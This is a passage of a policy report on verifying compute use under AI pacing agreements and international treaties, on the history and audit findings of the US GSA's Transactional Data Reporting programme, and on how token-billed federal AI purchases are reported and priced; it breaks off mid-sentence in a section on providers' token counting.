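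Sorting capabilities work from other work is the hardest part of this step. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. That definition would be impossible to game, but it would leave the company no compute for safety research or customers. They settle for a narrower one and, in doubtful cases, would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work.

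The AI Futures Project's August paper avoids some of this sorting by letting a company count compute as safety research only if it publishes the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company would gain little from disguising capabilities work as safety research, since competitors could use the published results too. But safety researchers might avoid studying the company's most advanced systems, because publishing the code would reveal how those systems work.

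In the third step, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give this example of a company that has not slowed down:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges feed back into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
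| Idle | 7% |

The first and third rows both cover work that improves the company's models, so capabilities work takes a total of 66 percent. In a second example, after a slowdown, capabilities work takes 20 percent and ordinary customer service rises to 51 percent.

Larkfield would have to fill in every row, so it could no longer leave out its unexplained 80,000 chip-weeks, which are 17 percent of its compute. If 7 percent was idle, as in the example, it would have to assign the other 10 percent to some kind of work, with matching log entries.

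The company would also publish its methods, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. It would choose the projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that class were mislabelled, there would be about a 4 percent chance that none of the 30 projects was mislabelled. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be 55 percent. Readers would also have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

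In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under this pressure.

If the 6 percent refers to a company's total compute, how much it matters depends on the rule. An auditor could easily tell whether capabilities work had fallen from 66 percent to 20. A strict limit would be harder to police. Under the 15 percent cap that Dean and Larsen consider, a company that reported exactly 15 percent might really be at 21.

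How much compute an audit could miss also depends on the company's size. At 40 percent utilisation, 6 percent of Larkfield's chips could perform about 0.2 × 10²⁵ operations in sixteen weeks, well below the EU threshold. At a company with ten times as many chips, the same 6 percent could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵, enough to train an undeclared model larger than the one Larkfield declared. An audit good enough to show how a large company divides its compute may therefore be too coarse to rule out one forbidden training run.

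The 6 percent is a forecast for a system that nobody has built. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published relatively quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any given detail. The logging seems the most realistic part. Companies already track compute to control their costs, and under the proposal they would mainly have to attach more information to each job and keep it where an auditor can read it.

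The companies in the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December, which may be before the logs are available. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed closer supervision. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his plan, which would place outside evaluators from organisations such as METR inside frontier companies, with ongoing access like that of employees. They could look at the scheduling records for a company's chips, which would be much better than reading its reports.

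Expectations for the next few years should still be modest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level could rule out significant deception.

### Six layers for international agreements

Verification is even harder between countries. An American auditor with access to an American company's offices would not reassure China, and the reverse is also true. A government might help a company conceal a violation.

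Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for methods that could work even then. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so smaller users would not be inspected. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared model and its outputs came from the declared process, and that the models, data and code had the properties the agreement required. They would also have to account for all the compute in known data centres and make sure there were no hidden ones.

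The paper proposes six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, should be enough to verify compliance, and the others would provide backup if it failed.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features are already common for cybersecurity; verification needs more research |
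| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, while a trusted cluster checks whether the declared work is accurate and adds up to the expected total | Needs research, sensors and trusted clusters |
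| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computer networks and communications | Already exists, but other countries can't easily verify the findings |

Only the three layers that rely on people exist today or could exist soon. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers are. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

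Baker and colleagues describe all six layers as largely independent, but whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering seem less independent of each other than of the technical layers. A small, loyal team would weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews and give intelligence agencies fewer people to recruit, while a power meter works the same way however loyal the staff are.

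The technical layers could eventually leave smaller margins of error, but Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around them until research progresses substantially. For example, Nvidia's H100 chip already contains counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Purpose-built circuits could take up less than 1 percent of the chip. But Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough to be useful. A project that began in early 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

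The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagree about whether verification hardware good enough for use between states can be built. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The Board suggests starting with simpler methods, such as records that are hard to falsify. It also raises the possibility of neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

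Even reliable instruments will sometimes give false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that these could ruin an agreement in two ways. If a country can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, the instruments won't deter it from cheating. If inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The parties would therefore need to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common. They would also need to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice.

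*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise, reports that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads were still not ready for use in December 2026. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to make sure they stayed off. With those tools, countries could switch the data centres back on for permitted work, such as serving customers, without taking each other's word for what the chips were doing.

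## What happened when US procurement replaced price disclosure with transaction reports?

In 2016, the General Services Administration (GSA) offered contractors Transactional Data Reporting (TDR), under which they report their sales instead of disclosing their commercial prices. TDR applies to the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), the GSA catalogue from which US agencies buy goods and services ranging from copy paper to engineering advice. GSA has since made the reports compulsory, although its auditors keep finding that most of the data cannot be used to compare prices.

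Federal rules let other agencies rely on GSA's finding that a catalogue price is fair and reasonable. For orders under $250,000, a buyer only has to look at the offers of three contractors. So if GSA accepts too high a price for a chair, any agency that orders the chair without negotiating pays too much.

### Negotiating from the seller's best price

Suppose a furniture maker lists a chair at $400 and sells it to a hotel chain for $280. Under the older system, the maker had to disclose its discounts to commercial customers on a form called Commercial Sales Practices. A GSA contracting officer, who negotiates and signs the contract, then aimed for the most favored customer price, which was the best price the maker gave anyone buying in similar quantities and on similar terms. In this case, that was the hotel chain's $280.

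The price reductions clause protected that bargain after the contract began. The contract named a customer, or a class of customers, as the benchmark. If the maker later gave the hotel chain a further discount, it had to lower the government's price too. The older system also relied on sellers' self-reports, but they covered prices that the government had no other way to see.

In the rule that introduced the exchange, GSA (2016) argued that this system no longer worked well. Many contractors were now resellers with few or no commercial customers, so they had no useful best price to disclose. For ordinary commercial goods, the government was too small a buyer to influence market prices. When contractors did cut their prices, it was usually because of competition, not the clause.

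GSA also wanted to make "horizontal" comparisons, which set one company's price against other companies' prices for the same item. The older "vertical" method compared the prices one company charged different customers. Agencies had paid from $450 to $1,300 for laptops with the same configuration, and a buyer who could see that range would have had a strong argument against paying $1,300.

Smaller programmes had already shown some benefits from transaction data. Parcel delivery records showed that express air shipments accounted for 90 percent of revenue in 2009, and agencies cut this share to 60 percent by 2015 by sending more parcels by road. Savings on office supplies rose from 10 percent to nearly 30 percent between 2010 and 2015. But GSA had combined the data with new buying strategies and more competition, so it's unclear how much of the savings came from the data.

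### The price of reporting

GSA estimated that replacing the disclosures with transaction reports would save contractors a net $29 million a year. MAS contractors would save $44 million by no longer making the disclosures and spend $12 million on the reports. Contractors on some other government-wide contracts, who had never made the disclosures, would spend $3 million on the reports. The $44 million was a rough allocation. GSA took its $102 million estimate for the whole catalogue and assigned 43.2 percent of it to the pilot because the pilot's contracts accounted for that share of sales.

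Contractors thought GSA had badly underestimated the work of reporting. GSA first estimated that the reports would take 6 hours to set up and 31 minutes a month to file. In an industry association's survey of its members, small businesses expected to spend 232 hours on setup and 38 hours a month on filing, while larger ones expected 1,192 hours and 68 hours a month. GSA raised its estimates to 240 hours for setting up an automated system and as much as 48 hours a month for filing.

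These objections led GSA to give up more of the information it already received than it had planned. In its 2015 proposal, GSA would have stopped tracking a benchmark customer but kept the right to ask for commercial discounts at any time. Contractors replied that they would still have to monitor their commercial prices, which had made the old system expensive. GSA agreed to drop both requirements, partly because it had raised its estimate of the burden of the new reports.

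According to *GSA's Transactional Data Reporting Pilot Is Not Used to Affect Pricing Decisions* (2021), a report by GSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the office supported transaction data in 2015 as an additional tool but objected to losing the commercial data and the price protections. It also doubted that GSA could get complete and accurate records from contractors.

GSA considered getting this data from the government's own sources, including GSA's ordering websites, government purchase cards, the federal contract database and electronic invoices. It concluded that none of them would cover enough purchases in enough detail any time soon, so it had to ask sellers what the government had paid.

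The 2016 rule included some safeguards. A contracting officer who could not establish that a price was fair could still ask the contractor for more information. GSA also promised not to expand the pilot until it had at least a year of experience and had carefully evaluated the results.

### Seven million lines of data

Contractors began filing monthly reports in October 2016. Each line of a report covers one sale and has about a dozen fields, including the manufacturer, part number, unit and price. By November 2019 GSA had collected nearly 7 million lines from about 2,300 contracts.

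It was already unclear how to tell whether the pilot was working. GSA OIG's *Audit of Transactional Data Reporting Pilot Evaluation Plan and Metrics* (2018) found that the objectives were vague, some measures had no targets, and most relied on data GSA could not yet supply. GSA rewrote the evaluation plan.

The auditors reported in 2021 that only 38 of the about 240 people who administered contracts in the pilot had access to the data in October 2019. They interviewed 20 of the 38. None of them had used the data to judge a price, and 16 did not know how to open the data. Some mentioned a slide in GSA's training course that told staff not to use the data for price analysis or market research because the data quality was poor.

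The course covered how to access and secure the data, but not how to use them. An official said GSA had expected staff to know how to apply the data to their jobs. One contracting officer without access told the auditors she had no time to learn another system and was comfortable with the pricing tools she had.

The transaction data contained errors and gaps. One line recorded a sale of 0.02 washers. One manufacturer's name appeared in 39 different forms, and by December 2020 the General Services Administration (GSA) knew of a manufacturer with 143 forms. The most common entries for manufacturer and part number were still blank fields and "N/A". GSA officials said that the analysts who review contractors' records were responsible for checking accuracy. Several of those analysts showed the auditors a checklist whose only question about Transactional Data Reporting (TDR) was whether the contractor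 was taking part.

### How the pilot passed

Two months before that audit appeared, GSA's senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses, rated the pilot "Meeting or Exceeding Targets". His *Transactional Data Reporting Pilot Evaluation for Fiscal Year 2020* (Koses, 2021) gave it 30 of a possible 38 points, and it needed 27 to qualify for expansion.

| Measure | Result for fiscal year 2020 | Points |
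|---|---|---|
| Completeness of data | 98.7% of entries for manufacturer and part number filled in | 6 of 6 |
| Use by contracting officers | All had access but made no meaningful use of it | 3 of 6 |
| Contract prices | Up 0.54%, against 0.79% outside the pilot | 6 of 6 |
| Burden on contractors | 61.3% of eligible contracts took part | 6 of 6 |
| Use by category managers, who coordinate purchases of one type of product | Starting to use the data | 2 of 4 |
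| Use by agencies placing orders | Some buyers had access | 2 of 4 |
| Total sales | Up 43.8%, against 0.9% outside the pilot | 2 of 2 |
| Small-business sales | Up 4.7%, against 0.9% outside the pilot | 2 of 2 |
| Cost of running the catalogue | No clear difference | 1 of 2 |

The pilot got half marks for use by contracting officers because they had access and GSA was working on the rest. Even with a zero, it would have scored 27 and reached the threshold for expansion. The data was meant to help these officers negotiate, but the pilot could have qualified to expand even if none of them had used it.

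Some of the full marks were also easy to earn. The completeness measure counted a field as complete if it contained anything, so "N/A" would count. GSA judged the burden on contractors by how many had joined, reasoning that they would join only if reporting was less burdensome than disclosure. That may be right, but some contractors might also have joined to avoid revealing their best price.

The price comparison is better evidence for GSA. It tracked identical items that stayed on the same contract all year, and prices rose slightly less inside the pilot than outside. The pilot had also done slightly better in the two earlier evaluations. This counts against the fear that prices would climb quickly once the price reductions clause was gone. But GSA compared changes in price, so a contract could start out expensive and still do well. GSA also added up list prices without accounting for how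 many of each item agencies bought. Contractors had chosen whether to join the pilot, which could have skewed the comparison. The auditors asked how the data could have lowered prices when contracting officers weren't using the data.

Other staff made some use of the data. Category managers could see it in an online dashboard, which had between 301 and 723 views a month from January to September 2020. GSA officials said this helped agencies study buying patterns, such as when they made certain purchases. But when the auditors asked for examples of the data affecting a price, GSA could not provide any.

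According to an earlier evaluation, GSA needed to show it could use the data before expanding the pilot. By 2021 Koses no longer saw a need to limit the pilot, although he acknowledged that contracting officers' use of the data clearly had to improve. His public post, *GSA Moves Into the Next Phase of Transactional Data Reporting*, described the programme as more effective and less burdensome than the old disclosures. The auditors recommended closing the pilot to new contractors and winding it down, but GSA refused.

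### From pilot to requirement

GSA next planned to extend the reports to the whole catalogue by November 2022, but postponed this after another warning from the auditors. Nicholas Goco, the OIG's head of auditing, writes in the memorandum *FAS is Expanding the Transactional Data Reporting Rule Despite a Failed Pilot* (2025) that a May 2023 audit found 87 percent of the sales reported for fiscal year 2022 unusable for meaningful price analysis. None of the 23 contracting officers the auditors interviewed had ever used the data to evaluate or negotiate a price.

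GSA had told Congress that it used the data for pricing and had offered one example. The auditors found that the contracting officer in that example had relied on an automated pricing tool instead. GSA agreed to work on the quality and use of the data, but on a timeline that "aligns with TDR maturation".

It then extended the pilot to 67 more product categories and added the transaction data to the pricing tool. From that data, the tool used only the median price of small orders, of about five units or fewer, as one of several inputs. Small orders are easy to compare, but their prices are little help to an official seeking a discount because the whole government will buy thousands of units.

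The share of reported sales that GSA could use rose from 13 percent in fiscal year 2022 to 35 percent in 2024, but was 27 percent in fiscal year 2025 up to 2 June. Services were the main problem. Of the more than $4.9 billion in service sales that contractors had reported that year, GSA could match only 2 percent, or about $100 million, to services on its contracts. It could match 23 percent of sales that combined products and services.

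The contractor may have reported the right price for a sale counted as "unusable" in these figures, but GSA cannot tell which item on the contract the sale was for. Services are harder to match than products because they have no part numbers. Before the pilot began, contractors had questioned whether anyone could make like-for-like comparisons of professional services or complex projects. GSA replied that the data would still be useful for market research and for comparing hourly rates.

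GSA's system warns a contractor when an entry matches nothing on its contract, but the contractor can ignore this "soft flag". In 2025 GSA was about to try requiring a small number of contractors with many flags to submit a plan for correcting them.

On 9 June 2025 GSA announced that reporting would become mandatory. *P-R-C You Later! GSA Previews Final Transition To Transactional Data Reporting* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the announcement as quiet. GSA said it would start with 62 categories of products and cloud services and add all the others in the next fiscal year. Services make up about 60 percent of MAS sales. GSA was planning new reporting standards for services but had not tested any before it decided to expand reporting. The news site MeriTalk reports that GSA announced full implementation in January 2026.

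### One cooler with three part numbers

GSA OIG's *The Processes FAS Uses to Ensure It Awards and Collects Accurate Product* (August 2026) examines more closely why the prices do not match. It covers the Federal Acquisition Service (FAS), the branch of GSA that runs the catalogue.

When a contractor offers a product, GSA's pricing tool searches the transaction reports, government catalogues and commercial listings for the same manufacturer name and part number. It then calculates a threshold price for the contracting officer to use in negotiations. If two sellers write the part number differently, the tool treats their products as different items.

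One product the auditors examined was an Igloo cooler, which the manufacturer numbers 385-451. Contractors had reported sales of it as "385-451", "451" and "451 89886527". The tool found no transaction price for it, even though the auditors had taken the cooler from the transaction reports. The auditors calculated a median price of $57.01 from the correctly numbered sales and $54.14 from all three versions. An officer who saw only the correctly numbered sales would have negotiated from a figure about 5 percent too high.

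Some contractors change part numbers for a good reason. One manufacturer uses the number 710W for every size of a sanding disc, but the three-inch disc costs $20.75 and the eight-inch disc costs $86.43. GSA's online shop can't offer several sizes under one number, so a contractor adds its own code for each size. Without the codes, the prices of different discs would be mixed together, but the codes make it hard to find the same disc at another seller. GSA allows the codes but does not require contractors to use the same ones.

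The checks meant to catch mistakes in sales reports are weak. GSA's data quality dashboard compares the part number in a sales report with the one in the same contractor's catalogue, so it misses a number that is wrong in both. One contractor's catalogue listed a single Samsung monitor under four incorrect part numbers, and GSA staff had approved them all. GSA's analysts are supposed to check part numbers when they review a contractor, but they had not done so in 12 of the 20 reviews that the auditors examined.

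The auditors ran 52 part numbers from the transaction reports through the pricing tool. GSA replaced that tool in October 2025, so the auditors later ran the same part numbers through the new one.

| Result for the 52 part numbers | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prices found in all available sources | 12 | 11 |
| No price found in any source | 9 | 18 |
| No price found in the transaction reports | 31 | 36 |

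The newer tool found no transaction price for 36 of the 52 part numbers (69 percent), although contractors had reported selling all 36. This figure may not apply to the whole catalogue, because the auditors chose the sample by judgement from top-selling categories, and 12 of the part numbers were for two-way radios, whose add-ons are unusually hard to compare.

Timing may also partly explain why the newer tool did worse. The sales were from February and June 2024, so they were more than a year old by the time the newer tool came into use. The auditors expected the older tool to find sales from the previous 12 months. If the newer tool searches a similar period, it would have missed these sales even with perfect part numbers. The auditors acknowledge the difference in timing, but call the results "not encouraging".

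The older tool's results don't have this problem, because GSA ran that test in October 2024, within a year of the sales. Failing to find 31 of 52 part numbers is a poor result, especially for products that sell well.

### What GSA and contractors say

GSA's acting commissioner for the catalogue disputed much of the August audit. She said the 2024 data were out of date because GSA had since improved its catalogue software and its checks. She also said that a variation in a part number is not necessarily an error, and that GSA can check prices without identical part numbers because its systems group similar items even when contractors describe them differently. She considered a test at a single point in time too simple to judge GSA's method, which draws on a wider range of government contract prices.

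For products with many options, she said, GSA negotiates a discount from the manufacturer's list price because there can be too many combinations to price individually. She blamed many of the variations on the limits of the online shop. She agreed to give staff better tools and guidance for researching prices by hand, and partly agreed with the other five recommendations. She acknowledged that further improvements were necessary but said the audit had not shown how much the inconsistencies cost.

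The auditors had answers to some of this. The newer tool's user guide says it finds products with the same manufacturer, part number and unit, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that identical part numbers are unnecessary. The auditors had also sampled contracts that used the improved catalogue software. In one contract with 71,493 products, the pricing tool found nothing for 1,692 of them and no government price except the contractor's own for another 12,216. That left staff to research nearly a fifth of the products by hand.

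GSA's largest claim, made by its acting commissioner, is that a new pricing algorithm would save about $643 million a year, the midpoint of its estimate. Agencies and other authorised buyers purchased $11.2 billion of products through the catalogue in fiscal year 2024, so the savings would be nearly 6 percent if they all came from products. The acting commissioner also cited internal and external studies that found savings compared with commercial prices. GSA did not give the auditors any support for the $643 million figure during the audit, and they did not review the figure.

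GSA had made a broader case for the programme in 2021, saying that TDR brought lower government prices, a lighter burden on contractors and stronger sales growth for small businesses (quoted in the Inside Government Contracts law blog post *The End of CSP and PRC Requirements*, 2021). The claim about burden is the most plausible for small firms. Under the old rules, they had to prepare disclosures and monitor their commercial prices before they had sold anything. About a third of MAS contractors reported no sales in fiscal year 2015, and under TDR these contractors would have almost nothing to report.

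Contractors have mixed views. At a public meeting in 2015, industry representatives generally opposed the new reports but welcomed the end of the price reductions clause. After GSA issued the final rule, the Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade group, sent it 65 questions. Participation rose steadily while the pilot was voluntary, which suggests that many contractors preferred reporting to the old requirements.

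Some have worried more about how GSA would use the data than about the work of supplying it. A critic quoted by Federal News Network complained that one of the audits was overwhelmingly about cost, even though the data was not supposed to start a race to the lowest price. He also asked how GSA would judge the value of services. The 2016 rule does tell officers to consider warranties, delivery times and other terms alongside price. A more expensive cooler may come with faster delivery, and neither the tool's median nor the auditors' median accounts for that.

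### Did agencies pay too much?

The audits provide strong evidence that the data are poor. The 73 percent and 98 percent figures come from GSA's own dashboard, and in 2021 an evaluation by GSA also found that contracting officers were not meaningfully using the data. GSA has disputed how much the flaws matter and whether they persist, but it has not disputed that contractors describe the same product in many different ways.

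There is much less evidence of overpayment. The auditors write that agencies "may" overpay or are "at risk" of it, and they have not estimated a total. The 5 percent error for the cooler is in a figure used for negotiation, and an officer might have got a good price anyway. The cooler is also only one example, which the auditors chose to illustrate the problem.

Their best argument is that comparing government prices with each other won't reveal when all of them are too high. Goco argues that under TDR, GSA mainly checks whether a price is competitive with other government contracts. In the earlier example, the hotel chain paid $280 for a chair. Suppose three other furniture makers sell similar chairs to the government for $330, $340 and $350. A new offer of $335 looks reasonable next to these, and an officer who no longer sees the hotel chain's price has no reason to ask for $280.

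The product tool searches commercial listings, which should help, but listings give a company's public asking price, not the price its best customer gets. A 2022 audit also found cases where staff accepted a price because it was in line with other government prices, even though the tool had found a better commercial one. For services, GSA's main tool compares hourly rates in existing government contracts.

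The older system did not necessarily get better prices. In its 2022 audit, *Federal Agencies and Taxpayers at Risk of Overpaying for Goods and Services*, GSA OIG could find no assurance that MAS contracts would give agencies the lowest overall cost. The audit covered contracts with and without TDR and found the price analysis deficient in both groups. Agencies might have overpaid for the chair under either system, because nobody had asked about the hotel chain or because an officer had the answer and did not use it well.

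The transaction reports replaced a demanding benchmark that GSA had applied unevenly, not a well-run system of independent analysis. For years, GSA staff could not use the data they received in return, and they went on checking prices with tools that mostly covered other government contracts.

Under its OneGov strategy, GSA instead negotiates on behalf of the entire government, and it reports significant savings from deals with Google, Microsoft and Adobe. This approach depends on the government's size as a customer, which a median price from orders of five units or fewer does not reflect.

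Finding out whether agencies overpay requires comparing what they paid with what the same contractors charged similar commercial customers. GSA can no longer do this routinely, because contractors under TDR do not have to disclose their commercial prices.

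## What do sales reports reveal when the government buys AI by the token?

Federal agencies now pay for some AI models by the token, at discounts that GSA negotiated through OneGov. The sales reports for these purchases show how much an agency spent and sometimes how many tokens it bought, by the seller's count. They don't show what work the agency got for its money.

### From $1 to a meter

GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that federal agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and Anthropic made its own $1 offer within a week. The table compares these offers with the prices on GSA's *Buy SI* page in late November 2026 ("SI" is the administration's term for AI).

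| Product | Earlier price | Price in November 2026 | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 per user | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

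Even with the discount, a busy agency would pay much more than before. A department that paid $1 for its first year of ChatGPT would now pay $3 million a year if its 50,000 employees each used $10 worth of tokens a month at list price.

For light users, the government's effective discount is larger than 50 percent. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says that governments also don't pay the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. If commercial customers pay for usage on top of that fee, an employee who uses $4 worth of tokens a month would cost a company $19 and an agency $2.

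Most of these sales go through resellers, firms that hold a contract in GSA's catalogue and sell other companies' products. GSA wants to deal directly with developers, but Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) found that only two of the first 13 OneGov vendors, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, held catalogue contracts of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic now also offer direct purchase, although GSA's price page still lists resellers as the contact for buyers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

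Agencies can also reach several companies' models through USAi, a shared platform that GSA runs. USAi was free when it opened in August 2025. Since September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, which GSA passes on to them. According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), GSA buys and tests the models and is working on standard telemetry (automatic records of activity on the platform).

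### Who reports the sale, and in what units?

When an agency buys AI by the token through the Multiple Award Schedule, the purchase falls under Transactional Data Reporting. According to GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule TDR User Guide*, reporting became mandatory for the whole Schedule in April 2026 and applies to cloud services that charge by usage. The company that holds the Schedule contract files the report within 30 days of the end of each month. If an agency buys Claude from a reseller, the reseller files the report, and its only source for the number of tokens is Anthropic's bill.

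The reports miss orders on contracts outside the catalogue. Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026) quotes a GSA official's remark at a forum on federal AI that some agencies may have used the OneGov prices to negotiate their own contracts. Also, if GSA orders tokens for the USAi platform in its own name, a report could list GSA as the only customer, however many agencies used them.

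GSA classes usage-based cloud offerings as "configurable services", for which the seller reports whatever unit appears on its invoice. If the invoice has no unit, the seller enters a code meaning "fixed price". The seller gives a part number only if its catalogue has one.

Suppose a benefits agency has a model review 10,000 case files in October. The model processes 100 million input tokens at $2 per million and generates 300 million output tokens at $10 per million, for a bill of $3,200 (all figures are invented). A reseller that itemises its invoices would report 100 units at $2 and 300 units at $10. A reseller that bills one amount for the month would report one unit at $3,200. Both entries are correct, but nobody could calculate a price per token from the second.

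If a seller reports only a total that GSA can't match to the catalogue, the seller has to upload a supporting document. In a draft notice before the change, GSA (2026) planned to require an itemised invoice or bill of materials. Under the user guide, sellers instead upload the government's own description of the work, such as a statement of work. Officials normally write that description before anyone knows how many tokens the job will take, so it's a poor substitute for an itemised invoice.

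GSA has also added a field for the type of cloud service, which can be infrastructure, platform, software or labour. These categories don't distinguish a small, cheap model from a large, expensive one. The model's name may appear in the invoice description, or the seller may give each model its own catalogue code, but neither is certain.

AI models probably belong under the catalogue's item number for cloud services. Hance and Piper (2025) told contractors in *Highly Configurable Products and the Cloud SIN* that this number includes cloud-based AI. Their slides also show that GSA's tool for looking up aggregated TDR prices covered only non-configurable products, which are simple items with a fixed base price, so agencies could not have used it to find out what others had paid for AI.

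The first reports on metered ChatGPT use are also arriving during a grace period. Until 31 December 2026, sellers whose contracts joined TDR since October 2025 face no penalty for good-faith mistakes in filling in the fields, though they must still report every sale.

### Half of what price?

Discounts are easy to compare across vendors, but a larger discount doesn't guarantee a lower price, because each vendor sets its own list price. GSA described the OpenAI deal as giving agencies more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing", but the announced terms fix only the percentage discount. If OpenAI raised its list price by a fifth, agencies would pay a fifth more and still get 50 percent off.

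Commercial customers limit how far a company can raise its list price, since some of them pay it too, but the largest may get discounts. The government's discount is ordinary if big banks routinely get 50 percent off, and very good if they get 20 percent off. Under TDR, the seller doesn't have to disclose what discounts those customers get.

Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same job. In the example below, two models review the same 10,000 case files at the same list prices, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Model A is the one from the October bill.

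| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 50% | 40% |
| Input price per million tokens | $2.00 | $2.40 |
| Output price per million tokens | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Input tokens | 100 million | 100 million |
| Output tokens | 300 million | 200 million |
| Bill | $3,200 | $2,640 |
| Files reviewed correctly | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| Cost per correct file | 40 cents | 30 cents |

Model A has the larger discount and the lower price per token, but each correct review costs a third more than with Model B. Even a perfectly itemised sales report would make Model A look cheaper, because it would show $10 for Model A and $12 for Model B but omit the files reviewed.

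With some other token counts, Model A would be the better buy, so the discount alone doesn't settle the question. For many jobs, even the whole token bill is a minor cost. If an employee earning $50 an hour spends three minutes checking each file, the checks cost $25,000. The agency would then care much more about the 800 extra files that Model B gets right than about either discount.

Long agreements add a further problem because companies replace their models quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale in July 2026, and by 10 September OpenAI was advertising GPT-6 Astra to governments. An agency with a 50 percent discount on GPT-5.5 would have paid the same as any customer buying GPT-5.6 Terra, a roughly equivalent model, at list price. The OpenAI discount covers ChatGPT models generally, so agencies can switch, but someone has to notice that switching is worthwhile.

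### Where does $1.4 billion in savings come from?

GSA claimed $1.1 billion in savings after OneGov's first year. In August 2026, the official quoted by Washington Technology put the total at $1.62 billion, including about $1.4 billion from limited-time AI discounts. By late October, GSA claimed more than $1.8 billion, including about $1.6 billion from AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026).

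GSA didn't explain in its announcements how it calculated these totals. In September it attributed the $1.4 billion to agreements that had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee, or about $33 a month for a year, which looks like the price of a business subscription. GSA may have multiplied the number of people with access by a commercial price and subtracted the few dollars that agencies paid. This is a guess, but it would explain how such small purchases produced such a large figure.

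That method overstates the savings because few agencies would have bought everyone a subscription at full price. Suppose an agency gives 50,000 people access for $1, and the commercial price is $30 a month. Under that method, the savings would be $18 million a year. But if the agency would otherwise have bought 2,000 subscriptions, it saved $720,000 a year.

A GSA official said in May that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, giving about 3.4 million people access to the technology, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. The value of the deals depends a lot on how many of those people use it regularly, which a TDR report of a $1 sale also couldn't show.

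GSA's figure could also be too low in one respect, because it leaves out agencies that used the OneGov prices as leverage in their own negotiations. And agencies got a year of capable AI almost free, which let them find out whether they wanted it.

Whether this was a bargain depends on what agencies pay next. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, argues in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that agencies bear the real costs of promotional prices later, once staff depend on a tool. She points out that federal procurement rules include a warning about sellers who start with prices below cost. Switching chatbots is easier than switching payroll systems, but employees build up projects and habits they don't want to lose.

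Metered pricing makes savings claims even harder to interpret, because the claimed saving grows with the bill. An agency that wasted half its tokens would report twice the savings of one that did the same work without waste. Anthropic estimated that its new agreement could save the government $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. If all of that comes from the 40 percent discount, Anthropic would have to sell governments tokens with a list price of $2.5 billion for $1.5 billion.

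### The seller reads the meter

The company that sells AI by the token also counts the tokens, and the customer has no meter on its own premises, as a household does for electricity. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* reports a complaint from the analyst firm Gartner that vendors aren't transparent about how they calculate and bill token use.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, analysed the incentive this creates. Software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. In their example, a model generates the word "Damascus" as two tokens, and the provider could claim that it was four. The customer sees the same word either way. The provider's profit is

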